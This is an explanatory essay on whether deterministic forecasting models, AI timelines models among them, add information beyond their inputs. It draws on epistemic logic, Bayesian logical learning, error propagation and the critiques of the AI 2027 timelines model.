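# Whether a forecasting model that only computes the consequences of its inputs adds information

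## What a deterministic forecasting model does and what logical omniscience assumes

A deterministic forecasting model calculates a forecast from a forecaster's assumptions, which completely determine the result. Project planners use such models, and so do people who forecast progress in artificial intelligence. People disagree about whether these models add information. Some say users can learn nothing new from a forecast because everything in it came from them. Others say users can learn from it because people do not see what their own assumptions jointly imply.

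Suppose a planner wants to know whether a factory will open on schedule. Ten things have to be done on time first, including the permit, the foundations and the delivery of the machines. She enters a 90% chance of being on time for each into a spreadsheet, assumes that the delays are independent, and multiplies the ten figures together. Before seeing the result, she would have said that the factory will probably open on schedule. The result is 35%, which surprises her even though she supplied every number and chose the formula.

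The ten probabilities are the model's inputs, meaning the numbers or probability distributions a forecaster feeds in, whether she measured or guessed them. The 35% is the output. The model's structure is the set of equations that connect inputs to output. The planner's spreadsheet multiplies the ten probabilities, which is correct only if one delay makes no other delay more or less likely. That is as much an assumption as any of the 90% figures, and it is easier to overlook because it has no cell of its own. If all ten steps depend on a single contractor who is either punctual in everything or late in everything, each step still has a 90% chance of finishing on time, but the factory now has a 90% chance of opening on time. If exactly one step is bound to be late and nobody knows which, each step also has a 90% chance, but the factory is certain to open late. The same ten inputs are compatible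 with any answer from 0% to 90%, depending on the structure.

Calculating the output is only part of what modellers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* gives a broad definition of simulation that also includes choosing the model, putting it into a form a computer can run, and studying the results to draw inferences about the real system. People learn things at some of these other stages. For example, a planner who has to list the steps in a project may remember one they had forgotten. The dispute is about whether the calculation itself adds information once the inputs and structure are set.

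### Seven doublings

AI timelines models forecast when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, called the milestone. Several start from the time horizon, a measure used by the evaluation organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. For example, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours. The doubling time is the calendar time the horizon takes to double.

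The smallest possible timelines model needs three inputs: the horizon today, the horizon at which the milestone counts as reached, and the doubling time. Its structure is one equation:

months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

In an illustrative case, the horizon today is 16 hours, and the forecaster thinks that a system will reach her milestone when it can handle tasks of 2,048 hours, about a working year. That is 128 (2^7) times today's horizon, so the horizon has to double seven times. This takes 28 months if each doubling takes four months, or 49 months if each takes seven.

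Every figure in the example is an assumption, and so is the premise that the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took a tenth less time than the one before, all seven would take about 21 months. The models that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in April and December 2025 have many more than three inputs. Their headline milestones, a "superhuman coder" and an "automated coder", are roughly AI that can do all of a leading developer's coding work. These models are calculations in the same sense as the example, even though they use random numbers.

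### Why random draws change nothing

A forecaster who is unsure of the doubling time can enter a distribution instead of a single number. Suppose she thinks any value between four and seven months is equally likely. The output is seven times the doubling time, so any output between 28 and 49 months must be equally likely, with a median of 38.5. She can work that out on paper. A Monte Carlo simulation approximates the same result by repeatedly drawing a doubling time at random from her distribution, multiplying it by seven, and storing the result. The median of the stored results will typically miss 38.5 by about a tenth of a month after 10,000 draws, and by about a hundredth after a million. Two runs will differ slightly, but the difference is an error in computing a quantity that was fixed before either run began, much like a rounding error.

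The method is most useful when more than one input is uncertain. Suppose the forecaster is also unsure how long a horizon the milestone requires, and gives equal weight to five, six, seven, eight and nine doublings (512 to 8,192 hours). Her central guess is still seven, but the chance that the milestone arrives within 30 months rises to 22%, from a little under 10% with exactly seven doublings. It rises because the cases with five or six doublings add far more early arrivals than the cases with eight or nine remove. Few people would guess the 22% figure, but it follows entirely from her two distributions and could be calculated by hand.

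In metrology, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a supplement to the standard guide on measurement uncertainty, describes Monte Carlo as a way to propagate the distributions of any number of input quantities through a mathematical model to one output quantity. *Why Monte Carlo Simulations are Inferences and not Experiments* (2012) makes the philosophical case. Randomness makes a simulation look like an experiment, but Beisbart and Norton argue that a simulation can produce knowledge only by inferring conclusions from the assumptions built into it. This holds even when the random numbers come from a physical device, since truly random numbers still give the forecaster no information about AI.

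A model is deterministic here if its inputs and structure fix its output. That output is a distribution when the inputs are distributions, so the term has a wider sense than in textbooks that contrast deterministic models with random ones.

### The reasoner who cannot be surprised

If the output was settled all along, the planner's surprise needs explaining, because one influential account of knowledge rules it out. The account comes from epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out at length in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Its usual form uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. An agent knows a claim if and only if the claim is true in every world she considers possible. Suppose she knows p, and q follows from p, meaning that there is no possible world in which p is true and q is false. Since p is true in every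 world she considers possible, q is too, so by the definition she knows q. This holds even if she has never thought about q, and however long the proof is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* derives the same result from two principles. The first is that an agent knows every theorem of the logic. The second, an axiom, is that an agent who knows p and knows that p implies q also knows q. Let p be "the horizon is 16 hours now and will double every four months for the next 28 months", and let q be "the horizon will be 2,048 hours in 28 months". If we count arithmetic as part of the logic, "p implies q" is a theorem, so the agent knows it by the first principle. If she also knows p, she knows q by the second. Neither principle is limited to steps as easy as this one, so together they imply that the agent knows every consequence of everything she knows, however hard it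 is to derive. This property is called logical omniscience. The same argument works for belief, which is what matters for forecasters because they seldom know that their inputs are right.

Hintikka did not think that real people are logically omniscient. He called it inadmissible to infer that someone knows q merely because she knows p and q follows from p, since "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q". On a natural reading, his logic describes what is implicit in a person's knowledge, including what she could never work out herself.

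Several later logics try to describe reasoners with limits. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, reviews one called algorithmic knowledge, in which an agent knows a claim if her algorithm returns "Yes" when given that claim. The algorithm returns "?" if it cannot settle the claim. This suits the planner rather well. When she works out in her head whether the chance of opening on time is below one half, she gets a "?" or a wrong answer, and with a spreadsheet she gets a "Yes". But Halpern and Pucella also note that if the algorithm is sound, then whenever it returns "Yes" the agent already knew the claim in the standard, possible-worlds sense. Whether running the algorithm gave her any new knowledge therefore depends on which sense of "know" is meant.

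*The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (Chen, Saffidine and Schwering, 2018) studies a logic that sorts beliefs into levels by how much splitting into cases they require. Level 0 holds the explicit beliefs and the most immediate inferences from them. In the paper's example, the explicit beliefs are that Sally's father is either Frank or Fred, and that whichever of them is her father is rich. It follows that Frank or Fred is rich. This conclusion appears at level 1 because it takes one split, into the case where the father is Frank, so Frank is rich, and the case where he is Fred, so Fred is rich. Harder conclusions need more splits, and the time that the known procedure may take grows exponentially with the level, whereas logical omniscience assumes that all of this reasoning takes no time.

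### Why probability theory has the same assumption

In the standard theory, the requirements on degrees of belief are no looser than those on knowledge, even though a forecaster can be 60% sure of something. Bayesian epistemology treats degrees of belief (credences) as probabilities and requires them to obey the rules of probability. As Pettigrew (2020) explains in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, those rules require a credence of 100% in every logical truth, however obscure, and forbid anyone to be more confident in a claim than in any of its consequences. The second requirement holds because, if p entails q, the probability of q is the probability of p plus the probability that q is true without p, so it cannot be smaller than the probability of p.

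Suppose a forecaster breaks this rule. She gives 60% to p, the claim about steady four-month doublings. She has not done the arithmetic, and 28 months seems too soon to her, so she gives only 40% to q and therefore 60% to its denial. The Dutch book argument, one of those Pettigrew discusses, is based on the bets she should then accept. She should be willing to pay $59 for a ticket worth $100 if p is true, and another $59 for a ticket worth $100 if q is false. The two tickets cost her $118, but only one can pay out because p entails q, so she loses at least $18 whatever happens.

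A second argument relies on accuracy instead of betting. Each credence's score is the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The total is the sum of the two scores, and lower is better. If p and q are both true, or both false, the forecaster's credences of 60% and 40% score 0.52. If p is false and q is true, they score 0.72. Credences of 50% in each claim would score 0.50 in all three cases, so they are certain to be more accurate than hers.

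Both arguments leave out a fourth case, in which p is true and q is false, because it is logically impossible. In that case both of her tickets would pay and she would make $82, and her credences would beat the rival pair by 0.32 to 0.50. Pettigrew, who builds on a 1967 paper by the philosopher Ian Hacking, argues that this omission is where the proofs assume omniscience. They consider only logically possible worlds, which assumes that the forecaster has already ruled out all the others. This was harmless in the problems to which people first applied Bayesian methods, since anyone who understands a coin toss can see that two heads in a row require a head on the first throw. It is not harmless for a model with thirty interacting inputs, whose consequences are much harder to see.

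Everyday behavior shows that people fall short of logical omniscience. Schwarz cautions in *Logical omniscience* that "credence" is a theoretical term, so nobody directly observes a person assigning less than 100% to a necessary truth. But we can observe a customer who miscounts his change and complains that it is wrong, or a chess player who makes a stupid move. Both had all the information they needed in front of them. This ordinary condition is called logical non-omniscience. A person does some logical learning when she discovers a consequence of her assumptions and changes her probabilities as a result, without any new observation of the world.

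Both sides can grant that 28 months follows from the forecaster's figures of 16 hours, 2,048 hours and four months, and that she calculated it without making any new observations of an AI system. A logically omniscient forecaster would have known the answer before opening the spreadsheet, but an actual one may have had only the three numbers and a vague sense that the milestone was "a decade or so away". This leaves the question of who, if anyone, learns something from the 28-month figure.

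## The case that a model returns only what was put into it

People who say that a forecasting model adds nothing may mean four different things. They may mean that a perfect reasoner who already knows the inputs to a calculation learns nothing from the result, or that errors in the inputs carry over into the output. They may doubt that mathematics helps with subjects whose rules nobody understands. Or they may think that nobody should act on a model without strong grounds for trusting it. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest.

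### A perfect reasoner learns nothing from the output

Only the claim about perfect reasoners has a proof. Suppose that a forecaster knows her inputs x and the function f that makes up her model's structure, and that she is logically omniscient. Let Y be the claim that f(x) = y, for instance that seven doublings of four months each take 28 months. Let A be any claim at all, such as "the milestone arrives before 2030". Then:

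1. Y is a truth of mathematics, so P(Y) = 1 before she runs the model.
2. Therefore P(A | Y) = P(A and Y) / P(Y) = P(A).

The last step works because Y has probability 1, so the case in which A is true and Y is false has probability 0. Her probability for any A is therefore the same before and after the calculation.

This holds even if the inputs are wrong or she does not believe them. She may regard the four-month figure as a wild guess and still know exactly what it implies. It also holds if the inputs are distributions, since Y is then a claim about the output distribution, for example that its median is 38.5 months. The random draws of a Monte Carlo run contain no information about AI, so they do not change this either.

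A related result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, covers people who do not know the inputs. Write I(W; X) for the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about some fact W. If an output is a function of the inputs X alone, then

I(W; f(X)) ≤ I(W; X)

A model's output is never more informative about the world than its inputs, and it is often less so. Seven doublings of four months each take 28 months, but so do four doublings of seven months each. A reader who sees only "28 months" cannot tell whether the forecaster expects fast progress towards a distant target or slow progress towards a near one. He may still learn a good deal from her forecast, because he did not know what she believed. But a perfect reasoner would learn at least as much from a list of her inputs and equations.

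Both sides can accept the reasoning in this proof. The open question is how nearly true its premise is for a particular person and model. It is close enough to true for anyone multiplying seven by four. But it was false for the planner who expected her factory to open on schedule and then got a forecast of 35%, and it is false for most people most of the time. This is why the economist Herbert Simon thought a simulation could teach people something even though it only works out its premises.

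### How errors in the inputs reach the output

Real forecasters also have a problem that the proof leaves aside, which is that their inputs may be wrong. "Garbage in, garbage out" is the objection that a computation cannot be more trustworthy than its inputs and structure. How far this is true depends on how much of each input's error reaches the output, and for small errors there is a standard formula. If the output y depends on inputs x₁ to xₙ, and each input is off by a small amount Δxᵢ, then

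Δy ≈ (∂y/∂x₁)Δx₁ + … + (∂y/∂xₙ)Δxₙ

Each derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ is the amount by which the output moves when that input moves by one unit. A forecaster seldom knows her actual errors, but she may have an idea of their typical size, expressed as a standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent of one another, their squares add up:

σ_y² ≈ (∂y/∂x₁)²σ₁² + … + (∂y/∂xₙ)²σₙ²

If the errors are correlated, every pair of inputs i and j adds the term 2(∂y/∂xᵢ)(∂y/∂xⱼ)ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, where the correlation ρᵢⱼ lies between −1 and 1.

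The accuracy of a total depends heavily on whether the errors in its inputs are independent. Suppose a project has ten stages in sequence, and the planner expects each to last three months, for a total of 30. Her estimate for each stage is typically off by one month, or 33%. If her errors are independent, the typical error in the total is √10, or about 3.2 months, which is only 11%. The percentage error is about a third of that in each input because some stages run over while others finish early, so the slogan is wrong in this case. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the typical error in the total is ten months, or 33%, the same as for each stage. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors, it is 7.4 months, which is closer to the perfectly correlated case than to the independent one.

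When a forecasting model runs on guesses, the errors in its inputs tend to lean the same way, because one person usually makes all the guesses and her general optimism or pessimism affects each one. The planner who gave ten steps a 90% probability each is an example. If her figures are typically off by five percentage points, independently of one another, her overall forecast of 35% is good to within about six points either way. But if she is an optimist and the right figure for every step was 85%, the forecast should have been 20%. If she is a worrier and the right figure was 95%, it should have been 60%. Writing 90% instead of 95% is a small mistake, but making it ten times lowers the forecast from 60% to 35%, so a plan that will probably succeed is forecast to fail.

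In the timelines example, the output is the doubling time (four months) multiplied by the number of doublings (seven). If the milestone requires a horizon of 20,480 hours instead of 2,048, or ten working years instead of one, the forecaster's target is wrong by a factor of ten. Reaching the higher target takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, extra doublings, which delay the milestone by about 13 months at four months each. If the target is right but the doubling time is seven months instead of four, the error is less than twofold, but it delays the milestone by 21 months.

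The factor-of-1.75 error in the doubling time changes the forecast more than the factor-of-ten error in the target, because the logarithm in the equation shrinks errors in the target, while an error in the doubling time counts again at every doubling. Probably few people would have ranked the two correctly without doing the arithmetic, since a factor of ten sounds far worse. This partly answers the objection, because even a forecaster with poor inputs can find out which of them most needs work. Here she should study the doubling time before she argues about whether the milestone takes one-year or ten-year tasks. The ranking also depends on how many doublings remain. With four left, the same error in the doubling time would shift the forecast by only 12 months, less than the error in the target would.

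When both errors occur together, the milestone arrives after 72 months, 44 later than forecast. Adding the separate delays of 13 and 21 months gives only 34. The other ten months come from the extra doublings also taking seven months each, and the first-order formula leaves out interactions of this kind. For errors this large, she has to run the whole model.

The objection has more force against a model's equations than against its input numbers. The formulas above describe what happens when a number is wrong but the equation is right. If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, the seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, and checking the figures of 16 hours, 2,048 hours and four months would not reveal this. A careful modeller can assign probabilities to several equations and treat the choice among them as another input, but this covers only the equations she has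 thought of.

### When a simulation beats intuition

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published its first timelines model alongside *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* (2025), the blogger dynomight first looked into technical questions about the model, such as which curve it should use, and then asked how much value the mathematics added. Dynomight describes an intuitive forecaster as someone who thinks hard and makes up some numbers, and a mathematical forecaster as someone who also makes up a model to plug the numbers into. Readers find the mathematical forecast harder to argue with, even though it contains just as many invented numbers, because the equations make it harder to see what the numbers mean.

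That is a fair complaint about persuasion, but it is also a reason to do the calculation. If a reader cannot tell what it means for each doubling to take a tenth less time than the last, the forecaster who wrote the number down may not be able to tell either until she works it out.

To separate good uses of mathematics from bad ones, dynomight compares forecasting the Earth's temperature with forecasting the number of countries that have nuclear weapons. Climate models cover air pressure, humidity, clouds, ocean currents, vegetation, ice, population, energy use and much else, and how these affect one another. Scientists basically understand how each part works and have put enormous effort into building the models, and no brain can work through so many interactions. A simulation of the spread of nuclear weapons would need the probability that Iran builds a bomb, the likely responses of Saudi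 Arabia, Turkey and Egypt, the same for Poland, South Korea, Japan and their neighbours, and forecasts of politics, economics and war in general. Simulation would in principle be the best method here too, but it would mean modelling the whole world, and one error anywhere could ruin the result. So dynomight would rather trust a talented forecaster who notes that the number has risen by nine in 80 years, guesses about 18 for the year 2105, and then adjusts for things like North Korea's example.

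This leads dynomight to conclude that simulation does better than intuition when the subject follows well-understood rules and those rules produce relatively complex behaviour. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, meets both conditions perfectly, while the probability that Jesus Christ returns next year meets neither.

The two conditions correspond to the objections above. If the rules are poorly understood, the model's structure is likely to be wrong, which makes its output wrong too. People can already see what their assumptions imply when the behaviour is simple, so, like the perfect reasoner, they learn little from a model. A model is useful when a forecaster has good reason to believe her assumptions but cannot see what they imply.

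Dynomight does not see the AI 2027 model as a case where simulation improves on human reasoning. The simpler of the two methods in the April model extends the trend in METR's time horizons, so it basically forecasts how fast a single variable goes up. In principle, a simulation of AI progress could have separate variables for computing power, money, data and algorithms, and could work through many combinations of them better than any person. Dynomight suggests that presenting the forecast as mathematics may even have made it look weaker than it was, by giving critics technicalities to attack. Someone who accepts that 80% success on year-long tasks would mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent should expect it soon unless the trend slows down, even if the equations are flawed.

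A calculation with one main variable can reveal more than this suggests. In the simple seven-doublings example, uncertainty about the number of doublings was enough to more than double the chance of an early milestone. The April model also included a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, and people are bad at working out the effects of such loops in their heads. But dynomight's argument does establish that a model of this kind contains little knowledge about AI beyond the trend and the modelers' opinions about how that trend will change.

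The alternative that dynomight proposes is to draw the opinions directly. Over a plot of METR's results at 80% success, dynomight scribbled 50 curves by hand, each a future that seemed plausible. In some of these futures the recent acceleration continues. In others AI companies stop spending ever-larger sums on training and progress slows. Treating the 50 curves as a probability distribution, dynomight then worked out when they reach three different time horizons:

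| | One-month horizon | One-year horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of curves that get there by 2050 | 94% | 88% | 54% |
| 10th percentile date | 2028.7 | 2029.5 | 2029.2 |
| Median date | 2032.3 | 2034.8 | 2037.7 |
| 90th percentile date | 2039.3 | 2041.4 | 2045.0 |

The percentile dates must cover only the curves that reach the given horizon by 2050. Only 27 of the 50 curves (54%) reach a ten-year horizon by then, so 2045 cannot be the year by which 90% of all the curves have done so. This reading would also explain why the 10th percentile is earlier for ten years than for one year, which would otherwise be impossible because a curve must pass one year before it reaches ten. Over all 50 curves, the median date for a ten-year horizon is 2045 or later, so 2037.7 is at least seven years too early to be dynomight's even-odds date.

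The scribbles are also a deterministic model. The inputs are 50 curves, and the structure is a rule for counting them with equal weight. Dynomight has removed the equation that generates the curves, so the forecaster applies her judgement to whole futures, which she can reject by eye, instead of to parameters whose effects she has to compute. Dynomight recommends the exercise mainly because it makes the assumptions explicit and easy to read. But whoever draws the curves has to combine the effects of money, computing power and algorithms in her head, and dynomight agrees that a formal model could do that part much better.

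### Whether to act on a model that nobody has validated

The computational physicist titotal, the April model's most severe critic, found fault with both its curves and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The critique ends with a general standard that, in physics, a model should have strong conceptual justification or empirical validation with existing data before anyone bases decisions on its predictions. Conceptual justification here means a reason, apart from the fit, to think that the equation describes how the process works. Empirical validation means that the equation reproduces existing data.

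The standard allows for rough models as an intellectual exercise. titotal objects when people take "shoddy toy models" seriously and base life decisions on them, and recommends plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI. titotal also thinks modellers must justify every complication. METR's trend had 11 data points at the time. titotal considered that too few for a model with six or more adjustable parameters, because a flexible enough equation will fit a handful of points whether or not it is correct.

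titotal drew six curves to show how little the data narrow down the forecast. Each curve arguably fits the same measurements and has a plausible-sounding story behind it. Some of the stories involve dismissing the early data points. In one, the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 is the new normal, and in another, progress levels off. The forecasts for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. titotal endorsed none of them. If all six curves fit the past data, that fit is not enough to justify acting on any one of them.

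The standard is therefore hard for any forecast of AI to meet, including a cautious one, and titotal declined to offer an alternative model. How strictly to apply it is a matter of judgement. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz traces many of the disagreements to how closely a calculation should match past data in a given context, and thinks titotal asks for too much in several places. In its defence, the AI Futures Project similarly said that running a model backwards in time is an important exercise, but that the result should not decide everything when it relies on one noisy trend joined together from three benchmarks.

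Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, and his colleagues agreed that the future of AI is less well understood than the things physicists model, and said that they had never asked anyone to trust the model completely. Their main reply, however, was that people who refuse to model fall back on "vibes", meaning unaided intuition, and that intuition and a model together are better than intuition alone. Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a great deal at the start and pays off over a career. Her decision will rest on a forecast even if she never states one. If she ignores AGI because it is speculative, she is in effect assuming that it is far away. If she avoids all costly commitments because the future is uncertain, she is in effect assuming that it may be close.

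*The practical value of flawed models*, another reply to titotal, extends this argument to people who do nothing. Its author had also distrusted the model's faster-than-exponential curve and had set its probability to about zero when running the code, an adjustment readers can make to a published model but not to a hunch. The author concedes the technical criticisms but argues that someone who declines to act on a bad model still acts on an implicit one, often a rule such as "staying in your current job is usually the right move". The author adds that AI forecasting will never have the rigour of physics, and that if AGI may come soon there is hardly time to wait for better evidence.

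Both replies also question whether "robust to extreme uncertainty" is usable advice. Lifland generally agrees with it, but points out that extreme uncertainty could mean giving AGI an equal chance of arriving in each of the next thousand years, or giving at least a little weight to the short timelines of people at AI companies. These lead to very different plans. *The practical value of flawed models* argues that there may be no robust plan in AI governance. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state-level policy at once, while someone who expects it in 30 years might build up expertise in industry or a federal institution. A compromise between the two could be poor in both cases.

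These replies establish that people cannot avoid forecasting, at least implicitly, but not that a model improves the forecast. The law student needs some probability that AGI will arrive while she is studying, but the probability from a simulation may be no better than the one she would have named anyway. Lifland reports that his recent explicit models seem to him far superior to his earlier, more intuitive estimates. His report is some evidence that modeling helps, though he is judging his own work and the milestone has not yet been reached, so the estimates cannot be checked against it. He also accepts that intuition may be better when a decision is minor or hard to break into parts.

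A forecaster is free to ignore a model, but the model can still do harm if its equations and graphs lead people to give it too much weight. A theorem in Bayesian decision theory shows that free information never makes an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average. But the theorem assumes that she gives the information exactly the weight it deserves, and an ideal reasoner has no use for a deterministic model anyway. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), an economics paper that politicians cited in support of austerity, looked much less convincing once other economists had corrected a spreadsheet error in it. A vaguer argument for the same policy might have persuaded fewer people. Whether a model and intuition together beat intuition alone therefore depends on how well people judge the parts of a question compared with the whole, and on how much they let the model's result change their minds.

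## The case that working out consequences is informative

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, argues in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996; first edition 1969) that a simulation can teach people something, even though he agrees that it is no better than its assumptions and that a computer can do only what someone has programmed it to do. He gives one argument about systems that people understand well and another about systems they understand poorly.

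### Correct assumptions with hidden consequences

Correct assumptions may still have implications that are very hard to discover. Simon grants that correct reasoning is a system of tautologies, meaning that its conclusions add nothing to its premises, but says that "only God can make direct use of that fact". Everyone else has to work out the consequences slowly and makes mistakes.

Simon's example is the weather. Physicists know the equations that govern the air at any one place, but so many variables interact that forecasters need a computer to work out from those equations and this morning's measurements whether it will rain on Thursday. Simon sees this as a larger version of solving two simultaneous equations by algebra. Similarly, engineers often know how each component behaves but not how the components will behave together.

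The mathematician John von Neumann made a related case for using computers in physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simulation, he noted that physicists had to run many difficult experiments merely to establish facts they should have been able to derive from theory. If such a fact is worth an experiment, a calculation that gives the same fact is also valuable, even though it involves no new observation.

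Simon also describes a simulation that taught economists nothing new. After the Second World War, A. W. Phillips built the Moniac, a machine that used flowing liquid to simulate an economy according to Keynes's theory. It was useful for teaching, but Simon says economists could easily have got the same results from simple mathematical versions of the theory. How much people learn from a simulation therefore depends on how hard its results are to find in other ways. The result of the seven-doublings calculation, like the Moniac's results, is easy to find in other ways.

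Even a very small model can have consequences that people miss. Suppose a forecaster thinks the amount of work done by AI systems will grow by the same factor every year for five years, and that this factor is equally likely to be 2 or 8. Over the five years, the work would multiply by 2⁵ = 32 in one case and by 8⁵ = 32,768 in the other, so the mean is 16,400, almost all of it from the faster case. She could miss this by averaging the two factors first and calculating 5⁵ = 3,125, which is less than a fifth of the correct mean.

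If she uses the average growth rate to estimate dates instead, she errs in the opposite direction. At a steady factor of 5 a year, the amount of work reaches 1,000 times its present level in 4.3 years. It takes 10 years at a factor of 2 and 3.3 years at a factor of 8, for a mean of 6.6 years. Her uncertainty therefore increases the expected amount of work after five years, but also makes the expected date of a thousandfold increase later.

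Both results depend on the growth factor staying the same from year to year. If each year's factor is instead 2 or 8, independently of the other years, the mean after five years is 3,125, as she first thought. But that mean is a poor guide to the likely outcome, because growth exceeds it only 19% of the time. She could hold all these beliefs about yearly growth without noticing how heavily her forecast depends on whether one fast year makes another more likely.

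### What a model can leave out

Simon thinks simulation can help even when people know little about the laws governing a system's parts. They usually want to predict only a few of the system's properties, which may not depend on most of the details. For example, an artificial satellite orbits according to the same laws as the moon, and its contents affect its orbit only through their mass.

Simon points out that science developed from higher levels down to lower ones. Chemists knew a great deal about how matter behaves before they knew about molecules, and a great deal about molecules before they had a theory of atoms. This was possible because behavior at each level depends only on a very simplified description of the level below. Otherwise, he says, the safety of bridges might depend on whether physicists had the right theory of elementary particles.

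Von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts is another of his examples. The mathematics requires the probability that each part works and how the parts are connected, regardless of whether they are neurons, relays or transistors. Similarly, the factory planner's spreadsheet needs the probability that the foundations will be ready on time but nothing about how concrete sets.

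The economist Thomas Schelling modelled segregation by placing squares of two colours, representing people, on a chessboard and giving each a preference for neighbours of its own colour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, both strong and mild preferences produced completely segregated boards after several rounds. Schelling did not need a detailed theory of how families choose homes to discover that mild preferences can have this effect. But the model alone cannot establish that mild preferences cause segregation in real cities.

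The weather argument gives little support to AI timelines models, because nobody has equations for AI research as well established as those for the atmosphere. Defending these models therefore requires Simon's argument about abstraction. That argument applies only if the date of the milestone depends mainly on a few quantities, such as the time horizon and the doubling time, and details like which company leads or which training method it uses matter only through their effects on those quantities.

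Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019 even though developers have repeatedly changed how they build and train their systems, which gives the claim some support. But the trend has also sped up, and titotal's six curves fitted the same measurements but gave very different dates. In Simon's examples, people had also tested the simplified description in the conditions where they used it. Engineers have loaded many bridges, but nobody has yet watched AI systems take over all the work of AI research, which is where the feedback loops in the larger models have most of their effect. A forecaster can calculate what follows from assuming that her few quantities are enough, but the calculation doesn't test that assumption.

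### Simulations as arguments

Working out the consequences of inputs is a limited kind of discovery, but it may still produce knowledge. In *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, Beisbart (2012) holds that scientists can use computer simulations to learn about a real system without observing it because simulations are arguments. He adapts the philosopher John Norton's view that scientific thought experiments are arguments.

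Beisbart argues that anyone could in principle rewrite a simulation as an argument that justifies the result exactly as well as the simulation does. In the seven-doublings example, the premises are the current horizon, the required horizon, the doubling time and the equation that connects them, and the conclusion is that the milestone will arrive in 28 months. He also argues that running a simulation amounts to going through the corresponding argument. Since the computer carries out most of the steps, he relies here on the extended mind hypothesis, which holds that a person's thinking can take place partly in the tools she uses.

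Beisbart argues that people can gain new knowledge from an argument even though its premises already support its conclusion. This would be impossible only if people knew everything that their existing knowledge supports, which he finds implausible. The conclusion can at least be new in the sense that the person did not believe it before. He asks anyone who thinks this is not new enough to explain what stronger kind of novelty they mean.

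On this account, "garbage in, garbage out" is true of simulations because it is true of arguments in general. A simulation justifies a belief about the world only if its premises are true and support its conclusion. But few people think that arguments are useless because their premises may be false. If the forecaster's premises turn out to be wrong, she has still learned what they imply. How useful that is to her depends on how seriously she takes the premises.

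Modellers' surprise at their own results also suggests that they learn from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Emily Parke argues that simulations often surprise the people who run them, partly because those people are not "computationally omniscient" and partly because they have not always written all of the model and code themselves. In a large forecasting project, one person may choose the doubling time and another the required horizon, and neither may have thought about how the two combine.

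A result can be surprising without being evidence about the world. Wendy Parker, another philosopher discussed in the entry, proposes a stricter test, taken from work on the statistics of experiments. A scientist should ask whether the simulation would have been unlikely to give its result if the hypothesis were false. Parker thinks people who evaluate simulations ask this too seldom, and often do little more than compare the output with observations side by side.

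Suppose a model assumes that each doubling of the horizon takes a tenth less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24, and the total never exceeds 40 months, however many doublings there are. The model therefore puts every milestone less than 40 months away, whether it requires a horizon of one working year or a million. An early date from this model is very weak evidence that the milestone is near, because the model would have given an early date in any case. But a forecaster who thought "a tenth less" was a modest adjustment learns that it implies unlimited horizons within 40 months, and she may well decide that she does not believe it.

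### The cost of computing a digit of π

Standard probability theory does not account for learning by working out consequences, and Bayesians have long regarded this as a difficulty. In a well-known example from the statistician L. J. Savage, a person has to bet on a remote digit of π. To obey the theory, she must compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than she could win. Hacking addresses this problem in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, first published in 1967).

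Hacking's solution is to replace the logically possible worlds in the betting and accuracy arguments with the worlds that are possible for a particular person at a particular time. As Pettigrew explains, a world is personally possible for someone if she has not yet ruled it out by observation, reasoning or some other way. Someone who has not computed the billionth digit of π has ten personally possible worlds, one for each digit, although only one is logically possible. She can rationally give each a probability of 10%.

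Under the same change, the forecaster can be excused for giving 60% to p, the claim that the horizon would double every four months for 28 months, and only 40% to q, the claim that it would then be 2,048 hours. Until she does the arithmetic, it is still possible for her that p is true and q is false, and in that case her bets would make money. The arithmetic rules that case out, so she then has to change her credences.

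Pettigrew works out how. Her credences must be a weighted average over the worlds that are still open to her. When she rules out a world, she removes its weight and scales up the others in proportion until they total 100% again. The table shows the result if she saw no connection between p and q beforehand and treated them as independent:

| World | Weight before the arithmetic | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
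| p true, q true | 24% | 37.5% |
| p true, q false | 36% | 0% |
| p false, q true | 16% | 25% |
| p false, q false | 24% | 37.5% |

The arithmetic raises her credence in q, that the horizon will be 2,048 hours in 28 months, from 40% to 62.5%. It lowers her credence in p, the assumption from which she derived q, from 60% to 37.5%. Other weights consistent with her original credences would give different figures, but p always ends at 50% or lower and q at 50% or higher.

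Critics object that the revised theory still requires people to be certain of anything that is true in every world they have not ruled out, and they might fail to notice that something is. Pettigrew answers that they cannot fail to notice, because their own thinking ruled out the other worlds. That doesn't seem to follow, because someone might rule out "p true, q false" on Monday and "p false, q false" on Tuesday without combining the two and concluding that q must be true. The missing step is easy here, but with thirty interacting assumptions it could be as hard as the original problem. Hacking's theory is still much closer to how people reason than one that requires them to know every digit of π.

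### Whether uncertainty about mathematics is really probability

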